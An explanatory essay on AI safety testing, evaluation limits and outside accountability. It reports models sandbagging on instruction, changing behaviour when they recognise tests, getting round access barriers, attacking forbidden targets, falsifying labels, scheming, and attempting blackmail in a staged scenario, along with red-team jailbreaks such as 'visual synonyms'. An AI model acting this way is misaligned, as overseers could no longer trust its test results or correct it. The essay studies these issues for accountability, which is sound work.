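# How public misunderstanding of AI safety testing affects outside accountability

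## AI safety tests, outside accountability and the argument that links them

AI safety testing means checking whether an AI system can or will cause harm. Companies that build large AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, test them before and after release. They publish results, mostly in long technical documents, and journalists report some of the contents. Some critics think this reporting does harm because it leads people to believe that tests showed more than they did, and so to ask for less outside supervision. Testing then replaces the supervision that these critics think is needed. Whether the critics are right depends on what tests can show, what people believe about tests, and how people act on those beliefs.

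### Tests, testers and readers

A safety test is any exercise meant to find out whether an AI system can or will cause harm. The term covers red teaming and evaluations.

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave, as an adversary would, to find its failures. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) traces the name to the US military, which assigned some of its own people to play the enemy in war games. The team was called red because the enemy during the Cold War was the Soviet Union. Computer security specialists adopted the term, and AI developers took it from them. At the hacking conference DEF CON in 2023, for example, more than 2,000 volunteers, including complete novices, tried to prompt large language models into producing harmful content.

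An evaluation is a structured test that scores a model on set tasks or scenarios, much as an exam scores a student. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, consists of difficult questions about laboratory work with viruses. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives results for an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, the flagship model that OpenAI released in November 2026. The model scored about 61 per cent on the questions it answered, against 21.6 per cent for human experts. A high score is worrying because the same knowledge would help someone trying to make a pathogen. Other evaluations count how often a model refuses dangerous requests, or compare how well people do a task with and without the model.

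People often use these terms more loosely than the definitions above. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop on AI testing in December 2024 and noted in its summary that people often use "red-teaming" interchangeably with simply measuring what a model can do. Workshop participants also agreed that no best practices for red teaming existed yet.

A system card is the document in which a developer reports a model's tests, results and safeguards at release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5.5 is typical in reporting both favourable and unfavourable results. Jailbreaks are prompts that get round a model's safeguards, and Anthropic found no evidence of one of critical severity. Anthropic also reported that Opus 5.5 refused malicious security requests at the lowest rate of the models compared when tested as an agent without the extra safeguards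 used in production.

An outside evaluator is a public or private body, other than the developer, that tests a model or reviews the developer's own tests. SecureBio, for example, tests models. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, a November 2026 post by Transluce, describes a review of a developer's tests, a six-week project in which Transluce staff work on site at OpenAI and examine how well the company's internal evaluations capture behaviour such as deception.

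Developers, contractors, nonprofits and governments all test AI models. Developers use their own employees and bring in outside specialists before a release, as *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) describes. OpenAI consulted more than 50 experts before it released GPT-4 in March 2023, according to Gillespie and colleagues, while Anthropic at an early stage hired several hundred untrained crowdworkers and told them to make its chatbot behave badly. Smaller firms can hire contractors to do the testing. Nonprofits such as METR test models too. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR as one of four organisations working inside the company as assessors, on terms agreed with OpenAI. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*, report that OpenAI first limited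 its GPT-5.6 model to "trusted partners" because the US government wanted time to assess what it could do.

The readers are just as mixed. Some are specialists who go through a system card line by line. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a long commentary, appeared four days after that model's release, and *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026), which focuses on the biology tests, appeared the same day. Policymakers read the results because they have decisions to make. Most other people presumably learn of them second-hand or from a line in a launch announcement.

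### What accountability requires

People use "accountability" loosely, often as a compliment. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article on the government of the European Union, Mark Bovens wanted a definition narrow enough to let people check whether accountability was present. He defined it as a relationship between an actor (a person or organisation) and a forum the actor answers to, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

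Transparency does not meet this definition. Publicly released information helps a forum do its work, but it may not reach anyone whose job is to scrutinise it. Bovens also requires that consequences be possible, even if the forum never imposes any, because otherwise the actor is only providing information that commits nobody to anything.

The definition is less strict in other ways. The obligation can be informal or taken on voluntarily. Bad publicity can count as a consequence, and consequences can come from someone other than the forum, as when an audit office exposes waste and parliament then puts pressure on the minister. So a voluntary arrangement between a developer and an evaluator could in principle qualify, depending on what the parties can do to each other.

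Bovens had public authorities in mind, but *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) applies his idea to machine learning. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on language models, adds that the forum needs standards to judge by. It also treats the relationship as absent if any of its elements is missing.

For the critics' argument, outside accountability means a developer's duty to explain itself to a body that it does not control and that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. Oversight is the standing power of such a body to obtain evidence, publish findings and require changes. Accountability can exist without oversight. For example, a court that hears a lawsuit over a chatbot holds the developer to account for that matter, but has no power to demand the test records the following year.

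One result from autumn 2026 shows how much about safety testing becomes public. Companies that synthesise DNA to order screen the orders for dangerous sequences, and one of SecureBio's tests asks a model to help evade that screening. SecureBio received early access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26. With an outer layer of filters switched off, the model refused 2.1 per cent of these requests, whereas earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. Versions with full production safeguards refused throughout. SecureBio delivered preliminary findings on October 30, and OpenAI supplied an altered version that refused every request. OpenAI released the model on November 17, and SecureBio published its account on December 2.

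Suppose OpenAI had only published the figures. Readers could learn something from them about the safeguards it chose to release with. OpenAI would be an actor giving information, but there would be no forum, because no particular person would have to read the figures and no reader could require OpenAI to explain why refusals fell from 100 per cent to 2. A reader who found the explanation poor could only complain or stop paying.

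The exchange before the release included much more of what accountability requires. SecureBio chose its own methods, found a fault and reported it, and the model changed, so there was examination, judgement and a consequence. But the developer was under no obligation to SecureBio, which describes its testing as a way to help developers understand and reduce the risk of misuse. That is an adviser's role, and an adviser whose client ignores the advice can do little except publicise the problem. A body with oversight powers could have demanded the explanation and delayed the release until the developer gave it.

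### The argument in five premises

The critics have mostly made this argument in pieces. Red teaming indicates how a model might fail, CSET observes, "but that indicator is often treated as a guarantee". Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, writes that developers present results in system cards and press releases as evidence that a model is safe enough to deploy, and that regulators have begun to rest their decisions on them. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) contains the harsher charge that red teaming can become "security theater", a show of action that companies put on whenever people worry. Put together, the pieces make a chain:

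1. Safety tests support narrow claims, about what a particular version of a system did under particular conditions.
2. Company and press accounts present those results as a broader assurance that the system is safe.
3. Audiences take the broader meaning. They acquire false reassurance, which is a belief that a system is safer or better supervised than the evidence behind the belief supports.
4. Because they feel reassured, they demand less of outside bodies.
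5. Those who could establish oversight therefore accept weak testing in its place.

The argument depends heavily on the causal links expressed by "because" and "therefore." A country might have weak oversight because companies lobbied well, or because its government feared falling behind a rival, while its citizens also happened to misread system cards. Each observation would then look right, but the argument would still be wrong, because the misreading would not have caused the weak oversight. The whole argument is also less likely to be true than any one of its premises. Someone who gives each of the five premises an 80 per cent chance of being true, assuming the ones before it, should give the whole argument about 33 per cent.

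### Whose misunderstanding

Premises 3 and 4 refer to "audiences" without specifying which ones. Gillespie and colleagues write that red teaming eases the fears of the public, governments and financial stakeholders. These groups read different things and have different powers.

Members of the public can vote, answer opinion polls and write to their representatives, but they cannot summon a company. Bovens doubted whether the public is a full forum, because it often has no means of judging and sanctioning, and its boundaries are unclear. If the argument holds for the public, it does so indirectly, through the absence of public pressure on politicians.

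Legislators and the regulators they appoint can create a forum or be one. They may be easier to mislead than their staff and ability to call witnesses would suggest. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) points out that senior government decision-makers may lack the expertise to follow technical information, that British regulators reported difficulty recruiting people who know AI, and that fewer than 1 per cent of new AI PhDs in the United States go to work for the government.

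Buyers and investors can withhold money or attach conditions to it. In interviews for *Impact Assessment Card* (2025), a study of how to present an AI system's risks and benefits, some participants expected to use safety information, often in a hurry, before buying or subscribing to a service. But buyers and investors have narrower interests than the public. For example, a bank that wants a customer-service chatbot may learn what it needs to know about false answers from a test, and have no reason to ask whether the same model could help someone make a weapon.

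The argument can therefore hold for one group and fail for another. If the public distrusts AI companies but legislators find their system cards impressive, a poll of the public would show premise 3 failing, yet the legislature might settle for voluntary testing. In the reverse case, voters are complacent but a suspicious committee chair writes a strict law. Premises 3 and 4 support the conclusion only if they are true of the same group and that group has some influence over whether oversight comes about.

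### What would count against each premise

Premise 1 would be false if test results reliably predicted how models behave once millions of people use them, including any rare and severe harms. It could also be partly false, because Kaur argues that one can calculate which claims a given test supports. If those included the claims that matter to the public, the narrowness of the tests would be harmless.

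Researchers can settle premise 2 by comparing samples of company statements and news reports with the underlying tests. The premise is doubtful if these accounts usually give a test's limits as much prominence as its result, or if most coverage alarms readers. A few glaring headlines are weak evidence for or against it.

Testing premise 3 requires asking readers. An experiment might show people a real announcement and then ask what the company tested, what it left untested and who checked. Readers who describe the test roughly correctly, or who don't believe the company, would be evidence against the premise. General trust in AI is poor evidence either way, because people can trust a system for reasons unrelated to tests.

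Premise 4 needs causal evidence. People who think well of AI companies may both believe the tests and oppose regulation, without either attitude causing the other. A better study would randomly assign some people to receive information about testing and others to receive none, then compare how much outside supervision each group wants. If the informed group wants at least as much as the other, the premise fails for people like them. Testing can increase support for regulation in particular cases. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), some people in the field called for new regulation after an outside report on Anthropic's use of AI to speed up its own model development. But that report was alarming, and the premise concerns reassuring results.

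Evidence on premise 5 has to come from what governments, buyers and investors did. It would count against the premise if legislators passed binding powers while voluntary testing was widely visible, or if they rejected oversight on grounds of cost or competition and nobody mentioned the companies' tests. It would support the premise if officials openly cited the tests as their reason for leaving a power out.

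## What a passed safety test shows and what it leaves open

The critics' first premise is that safety tests support only narrow claims. One example comes from OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, a model it released in September 2026. The company gave the model very hard hacking exercises, each of which required it to break into a particular target and retrieve a hidden string of text, the "flag". OpenAI also hid a second flag in a nearby part of the test system that was easier to reach but outside the assignment. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, mounted a substantial attack on this forbidden location in 55.4 per cent of attempts at its highest reasoning setting. Astra never attacked it, but OpenAI wrote in the system card that this result does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in the real world.

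That zero shows that Astra is safe only if the tests covered the ways people will use the system, and the testers tried hard enough to bring out bad behaviour and measured the harm people worry about. The system they tested must also be the one people get.

### From "no failure found" to "safe"

Coverage is the easiest of these assumptions to doubt, because the same system card contains a counterexample. In another test, Astra ran into a barrier during office work, such as a message denying it access to a file, and was supposed to respect it. It looked for a way round the barrier in 19 per cent of runs. That was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol's 64 per cent, but someone who had seen only the hacking result would have expected a rate near zero. Results may not carry over even within one field. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* reports that performance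 varied greatly between areas of cybersecurity, so a low score in one area was not enough to judge how much help a model could give in another.

The assumption about effort matters most when testers look for dangerous abilities. *Declare and Justify* (2024) describes the usual procedure. Evaluators work out how a system might cause harm, design tasks that stand in for the harmful act, and try to get the model to do them. If it succeeds, the developer takes some action, such as holding back the release. The paper points out that when evaluators cannot get a model to do well on these tasks, they assume, without stating it, that their failure reflects the model's abilities and not only their own effort or skill.

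This is demanding because users keep finding ways to get more out of a model. They write better prompts, train it further on their own examples, or connect it to software tools. The AI Security Institute uses all these methods itself, and said it had a long way to go before it could claim to come close to what a well-motivated actor could achieve. It also described a pilot system that starts with quick automated tests, which experts follow with slower work if the results are worrying. This saves time, but if the quick tests wrongly suggest there is no problem, the testing stops there. The institute listed how often that might happen as an open question.

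A model might also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform in evaluations, the model could do so without the company's monitors noticing. The result does not show that Astra sandbags without being told to, but it shows that monitors can miss sandbagging, so a low score on a dangerous task is now weaker evidence that a model cannot do the task.

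What a passed test shows also depends on what the test measures. Anthropic tested a version of its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, without safeguards, on running online influence campaigns. The score fell in the range that the company associates with a threshold for harmful manipulation, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the campaign's targets were simulated. That seems fair, but a reassuring score on the same test should also be considered inconclusive. Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Reality Check*, make the broader point that most benchmarks examine a system's immediate output, often a single answer. Scoring single answers, however many, will not detect some harms that develop only as people use a system, such as overreliance.

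Finally, the tested system often differs from the one people use. Anthropic's outside evaluators test different versions of a model, some with training against harmful requests and some without. OpenAI ran many of its Astra tests without the filters that surround the model in its products, so those results may look worse than what users encounter. Changes after release can also make a product less safe than its test results suggested. The UK institute lists web search, further training and longer inputs as changes that might call for a new test. OpenAI published Astra's system card on September 3, and by September 29 it had added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra.

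### What a thousand clean trials prove

Even if all these assumptions hold and testers draw their prompts at random from real use, a clean result leaves a surprising amount of room for failure.

Let *p* be the share of conversations in which the model fails. The chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set this chance to 5 per cent:

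(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p*, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate, is about 3/*n*. If the true rate were higher than *p*, *n* tests would all pass less than one time in twenty.

After 1,000 clean trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3 per cent, which allows up to 300,000 failures in 100 million conversations. The true number could also be zero, and testers cannot tell from this result which is right. A product might survive 300,000 rude answers, but that many usable answers about making a pathogen would be a catastrophe. To lower the bound to 100 failures in 100 million conversations, testers would need three million clean trials.

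The bound also assumes that the person or program grading the answers catches every failure. If the grader catches only half of them, the bound doubles to 0.6 per cent. The bound also assumes that users behave like the average user, but an attacker can keep trying. At a failure rate of 0.3 per cent, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has about a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Gray Swan, a company that attacks AI systems to test them, tried to hijack Astra with instructions hidden in material the model was reading. OpenAI reports an estimated success rate of 8.5 per cent for attackers who get 15 attempts at each scenario, compared with 27 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

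This arithmetic assumes random sampling, but test prompts are rarely a random sample of use. A pollster who interviewed 20,000 people leaving one party's rally could still get the election wrong. A test of Astra by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, illustrates the problem. Apollo gave the model a simulated research task that involved labelling data. In 20,000 runs the prompt explained what harm inaccurate data would do, and Astra produced no false labels. By the 3/*n* rule, the failure rate should be below 0.015 per cent. In 10,000 other runs the prompt lacked this explanation, and Astra falsified labels in 17 of them, or 0.17 per cent, about eleven times the bound. The bound is correct, but only for prompts with the explanation, and nobody knows how often real users would supply one.

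Trials can also be too alike. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 4.5 on a test that used many similar variants of three staged emergencies, one of which gave the model an opportunity for blackmail. A thousand clean runs through three scenarios provide an amount of evidence much closer to that of three separate trials than that of a thousand.

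Misreading a test result can also make a model look worse than it is. Developers often pick prompts because earlier models handled them badly, and OpenAI warns that the resulting error rates do not represent average use. A model that fails on 5 per cent of such prompts might fail very rarely with ordinary users, but a reader cannot work out that rate from the test result without knowing how the test prompts relate to real ones.

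One remedy is to test on real tasks. For Astra, OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had previously given to AI models and kept each conversation unchanged except for the last turn, which Astra produced. Another model simulated the software tools' responses, and a monitoring program rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above, for actions such as deleting data without asking, while GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 on the same tasks. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large. The test is therefore good evidence that Astra misbehaves less than its predecessor on this kind of work, at least in ways the monitor can detect.

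It gives much less support to claims about the public. Neither model received a level 4 flag, which OpenAI reserves for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. The 3/*n* rule would put the rate of such actions below about 0.006 per cent, but only for tasks like those of OpenAI's own staff, and OpenAI cautions that outside use differs. The monitor also relies on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI reports in the same system card that Astra's reasoning has become less likely to reveal misbehaviour.

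### When the model recognises the test

A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. If it then acts differently, the result is unreliable evidence of how it behaves outside the test, and more trials cannot fix this. Drivers slow down when they see a speed camera, so we would learn little from even a million of its photographs about how fast they drive elsewhere.

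Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, so testers can count how often a model mentions that it is probably in a test. Apollo found such remarks in 41.1 per cent of Astra's samples at one reasoning setting, compared with 27.7 per cent for an older model, GPT-5.5, at the same setting. At the highest setting, Astra's figure rose to 50.6 per cent. Because of these remarks, and because it had only three days for its tests, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

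An outside evaluator had earlier declined to assess another leading model at all because the model mentioned being tested so often, according to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026). Anthropic also withheld the full results for Haiku 4.5's staged emergencies because the model had shown clear signs of recognising all three scenarios. The problem is spreading to Chinese models, which went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months, according to Chow (2026) in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*.

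Counting a model's remarks about being tested probably understates the problem, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, an explainer from a policy think tank, cites results from the UK AI Security Institute on Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified tests 80 per cent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 per cent of interactions. Its predecessor identified tests 72 per cent of the time and disclosed this in 11 per cent of interactions.

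Anthropic therefore also uses tools that interpret the model's internal activity. By this method, awareness of being tested shaped some substantive choice in 43 per cent of the automated audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. Three earlier models scored between 32 and 36 per cent. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much the awareness improved or worsened Mythos 5.2's behaviour. This is a serious gap, because a reader who knew that awareness halved the rate of misbehaviour could roughly correct for it by doubling the reported rate.

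Some experiments measure how awareness of being tested affects a model's behaviour. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk by the head of Apollo Research, describes an experiment in which researchers edited a model's reasoning. Covert misbehaviour increased when they removed passages about being tested and decreased when they inserted such passages into reasoning that had none. A small outside test suggests the same for a newer model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating on the task fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while Claude Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

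OpenAI has published evidence that models can behave worse in safety tests than in real use, the reverse of what one might expect. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied six models on long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six did worse in the tests than in comparable situations in real use. Telling the models that they were in a test made no significant difference. Telling them the test's correct objective shifted their performance substantially, and telling them an incorrect one shifted it in the opposite direction. The gaps were largest in the models that most often stated a wrong guess about the objective. This may be because a model that mistakes a restriction for a test of persistence, for example, will try to get around it.

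These findings can all be true, since they come from different models and tasks. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 openly available models, likewise treats noticing a test and changing behaviour because of it as separate questions. It argues that safety claims can mislead if they do not specify which kind of awareness was measured. The disagreement makes a clean result harder to interpret. Readers could correct for awareness if it always improved behaviour by a known amount, but at present they often do not know whether it made the behaviour better or worse.

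### What red teams do and report

A red team can follow up on what it finds, which may avoid some of these problems, but the term "red teaming" covers very different exercises. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compared six such exercises, mostly by companies, and surveyed 104 research papers.

Some red-teaming exercises tested for specific national security risks, but more tested for "harmful" behaviour in general. Crowdworkers and conference volunteers could only send prompts to a model and had about 30 to 50 minutes per task. Experts had looser limits and sometimes received versions without safeguards, and in two cases the red teaming lasted six or seven months. Some crowdworkers, pressed for time, kept attacking the same area because it easily produced harmful output, so harder areas may have gone untested.

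Reporting had no common standard. Specific examples of bad behaviour were published for only three of the six exercises, though one team released all 38,961 of its attacks. Developers often gave few details of their fixes, so it was hard to tell whether they were sufficient. Testers found problems in every exercise, and none led to a decision against releasing the model. Someone who hears only that a company "red-teamed" its model can't tell whether experts tested it for half a year or volunteers tested it for an afternoon.

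Reporting has improved since then. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic states which model configuration each test used and says it ran most of the tests itself. It also lists a Californian law and a European code of practice among the rules it now has to comply with. OpenAI prints its outside evaluators' reservations next to their results. In October 2026, METR published its own reviews of two sections of an Anthropic risk report.

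Testers' access to models has not improved as much. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, from July 2026, quotes testers who now get days with a model before release instead of weeks. They often share a single connection with other testers and quickly reach its usage limits. The public can now learn more about safety tests, but some of those tests have become more hurried.

### Certificates and claims that nobody can check

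A certificate would let people stop worrying about the details. The UK AI Security Institute said early on, before it took its present name in February 2025, that the science was "too nascent" for independent evaluations to work as certification, meaning confident assurance that a particular system is safe. The institute still thought testing was important because tests give a snapshot of what a system can do and push developers to improve it.

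The science has advanced since, but the institute's more recent work does not read like certification either. In the 2026 system card for Astra, the institute warns that it tested a small range of undesired behaviours and might have missed others, and that models may act differently outside a simulation.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too general and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 contains a possible example. After several incidents in which its models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests, the company raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low". The change may well be sensible, but it is hard to say what an auditor would have to find to show that "low" was wrong.

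Cotra proposes producing much more evidence first. Outside investigators should form hypotheses about the risk, test them however they can, and publish as much of the underlying evidence as possible. Readers could then reach their own conclusions and see which evaluators had done a poor or overly friendly job. Cotra admits that the evidence will never be complete, because evaluators have limited time and companies have secrets to protect.

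Companies do make some precise claims. An outsider with the data could check OpenAI's count of 34 flags against 73, for example. But that count concerns one model's behaviour on one company's coding tasks, and Cotra's complaint is about the larger questions. Most of the claims an auditor could check are too narrow to reassure anybody about those questions, and companies' reassurances about them are too vague to check.

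### What tests do establish

Defenders of testing can reply that all this concerns clean results, and that tests exist to find problems. They are right that the two kinds of result differ. If testers get a model to write a working attack on a computer system, they have shown that it can do so without needing a random sample, but a thousand failed attempts would not show that the model is incapable of it. Premise 1 is therefore much weaker for bad results than for clean ones. However, the critics rely on it mainly for clean results, since those are the ones that reassure people.

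Tests have a strong record of finding problems. In every exercise that Feffer and colleagues examined, red teaming uncovered harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. OpenAI and Apollo built tests for covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* reports that they found such behaviour in models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the researchers then studied how to reduce it. In autumn 2026 a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents, and METR reports that they discovered several new vulnerabilities.

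Findings like these change what developers do. OpenAI determined that Astra could discover unknown security flaws and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first of the company's models to reach the level OpenAI calls Critical, so OpenAI isolated it more tightly, encrypted its files and monitored its actions. SecureBio's finding about DNA screening also led OpenAI to correct GPT-6.2 Astra before release.

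Bad results are less conclusive about what a model *will* do. The UK AI Security Institute placed Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to be open by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. With a more explicit prohibition, it did so in 2 of 500. But Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated. The institute notes that the result would be much weaker evidence about the real world if Astra attacked only when it had correctly worked out that the targets were fake. It adds that other companies' models have called their surroundings simulated when they were partly real, so a model's belief that a target is fake is not much protection.

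The corrected GPT-6.2 Astra passed SecureBio's test, but this result has the same limits as any other pass. A developer may have repaired the general fault or only the behaviour that the test measures. OpenAI tries to find out which by building some tests after a model's training has finished, so that the training cannot have aimed at them. In one of these tests, a second program had refused Astra permission for an action, and Astra never tried to get round the refusal. In another, the office test with the barriers, Astra still looked for a way round in 19 per cent of runs.

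## How companies and news reports describe safety tests

The critics' second premise is that companies and journalists present narrow test results as a broader assurance of safety. Companies write the first account of most tests, and reporters often work from it, so any distortion could begin with the companies.

### What companies write about testing

In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) studied 75 documents that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had published on their websites by July 2025. They chose the companies by chatbot market share, searched each website for seven words, including "safety", "harm" and "trust", and kept 25 documents per company. Just over half were blog-style updates, and most of the rest were opinion pieces. The researchers used critical discourse analysis, a form of close reading that examines how a text makes some people look like natural authorities and some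 arrangements look normal. Two of them developed a set of labels using a sample of the documents, and one applied the labels to all 75.

Testing was central to these documents. The companies described safety as a cycle in which they anticipate harms, test for them, restrict how people use the model and learn from feedback. Anthropic compared evaluations to radiation monitoring at nuclear power stations and to the flight tests of new aircraft. The comparison is flattering to AI developers. Passengers can rely on flight tests partly because a regulator can refuse to certify the aircraft, whereas an AI developer usually runs most of the tests itself and then decides whether to release the model.

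De and colleagues used Bovens's definition of accountability and found little that met it. The companies assigned responsibility to themselves, users, governments and civil society, but left it unclear who would face consequences if a model did harm. They supported outside evaluations and some enforceable rules on transparency, but wanted the rules kept light. Anthropic asked for regulation "as surgical as possible", and Google argued that self-regulation, or regulation shared with government, worked best in the vast majority of cases. Google made an exception for uses of AI that could transform society, where it thought leaving the standards to companies would be undemocratic.

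Some of the documents weaken the critics' case. OpenAI wrote plainly that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab" and that it could not predict all the ways people would abuse its technology. De and colleagues are suspicious of such passages, because a company that has called its product unpredictable has an excuse ready when something goes wrong. They may be right about the motive. But if both confident and cautious statements count as self-serving, no document could ever count in a company's favour. Whether readers can find the limits of the tests matters more for the second premise, and readers of OpenAI's document could find them.

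The study has other limits, most of them acknowledged in the paper. It covers only three companies' public statements, and the researchers do not think their readings generalise. They left out marketing material that did not deal with safety, so they may have missed some of the product pages where a passing boast about testing is most likely. They also did not compare the companies' statements with the test results. The study is therefore good evidence that the companies were vague about consequences, but weak evidence that they exaggerated their test results.

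OpenAI has been open that building public trust is one reason it publicises its tests. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), which describes how the company uses outside testers, lists "enhancing public trust" in its abstract as a benefit of red teaming, alongside finding new risks. The paper later explains that independent experts strengthen trust in the results by reducing "real or perceived conflicts of interest".

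Inviting outsiders makes a test look more independent even if the company keeps most of the control. At OpenAI, staff generally made the first decisions about which areas to test, although the outside experts could widen them. The company also chose the model version as part of its test design. Ahmad and colleagues wrote that developers "might choose" to disclose the scope and assumptions of a test, which leaves disclosure up to the developer.

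A company that wants trust can also deserve it. The same paper reports that testers found real problems. GPT-4o, a model that could hold spoken conversations, sometimes imitated the user's own voice without being asked. Other testers got past the filter against sexual images in DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, by using "visual synonyms", which are descriptions of something permitted that looks like something forbidden. OpenAI strengthened the filter before release. Results like these are a reason to trust a company a little more, but it is a problem when a company asks for the same trust merely because it ran a test.

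By late 2026, at least one company had explained its own shorthand. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model scored better on a set of evaluations that someone built, and that the claim is only as sound as the evaluation behind it. This comes close to conceding the second premise, since it describes a broad phrase being used for a narrow result. It is also a clear correction, but Anthropic published it as advice on designing, running and reporting evaluations, which few people choosing a chatbot will read.

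A reader who correctly takes "safer" to mean "scored better" may still not know what the better score means. Cotra points out that companies report scores on various alignment benchmarks, but outsiders find it hard to tell whether training improved a model's behaviour or only taught it to do well on the benchmark.

### One model, two documents

The difference between short and long accounts of safety tests is easiest to see where a company has published both. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4. The launch announcement was mainly about how well the models wrote software. On safety, Anthropic wrote that they came with extensive testing and evaluation "to minimize risk and maximize safety". Readers can learn from this that there was a lot of testing and what it was for, but not what the results were.

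The announcement did contain one specific result about conduct. Both models were 65 per cent less likely than an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to take shortcuts or exploit loopholes. To its credit, Anthropic specified that this result came from tasks where models are especially prone to do so, but it gave no starting rate. The rate could have fallen from 60 per cent of tasks to 21 per cent, or from 3 per cent to about 1 per cent.

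The system card was about 120 pages long and much less reassuring. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 needed the stricter protections it reserves for models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons, so it applied them as a precaution. Apollo Research had tested an early version and advised against releasing it because it schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic attributed this to a fault it had since dealt with. The card also described an experiment in which Opus 4 tried to blackmail an engineer.

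Nothing quoted here from the announcement contradicts the card, and Anthropic published both on the same day. The two differ in what they stress and leave out. People who read only the announcement learned that Anthropic had tested the models thoroughly, but not that the tests had produced some alarming results, which were in the card. One pair of documents cannot show how common this is, but it does show that an announcement can reassure readers without containing a false statement, which makes the practice hard to police.

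### The charge of security theatre

The security writer Bruce Schneier popularised the term "security theater" for measures that make people feel safer without making them safer. Feffer and colleagues applied it to AI. They accepted that companies might be using red teaming well in private, but thought that presenting it as a cure for every possible risk came close to security theater.

*Security practices in AI development* describes a broader pattern in how companies respond to fears about AI. A company acknowledges a concern, then announces that it is already doing something that can address it. Red teaming suits this purpose because it sounds rigorous and can mean many things. On this reading, red teaming serves publicly to support an image of responsible innovation and to encourage policies that fit that image.

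The charge of theatre goes too far as a description of the tests themselves, but it fits some of the announcements much better. Theatre in Schneier's sense has no effect on safety, whereas red teams regularly find faults and developers repair some of them. A sentence in an announcement conveys almost nothing about the model, even if it is true, when the company could have written it before the testing began. A press officer could draft "we have red-teamed this model extensively" months in advance. A report that testers defeated an image filter with visual synonyms is more informative because it depends on what the testers found.

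Governments have written such sentences too. In July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments by leading AI companies, including a promise to carry out internal and external security testing before release. It put that promise under the heading "Ensuring Products are Safe Before Introducing Them to the Public", which claims much more than the companies' promise to test. This may be the clearest example of the step from testing to safety that the critics describe.

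### A public test at DEF CON

The public red teaming at DEF CON in August 2023 was a whole event used in this way. The White House had announced in May that several leading developers would open their models to public evaluation there. According to the announcement, the models could be "evaluated thoroughly" by thousands of community partners and AI experts. Officials said the event would give the public and researchers critical information and stressed that the testing would be independent of the government and the companies.

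The roughly 2,200 volunteers sat at laptops for 50 minutes at a time and attacked eight large language models without knowing which company's model they were using. The organisers set 21 challenges, one of which was to make a model reveal a credit card number that it had instructions to keep secret.

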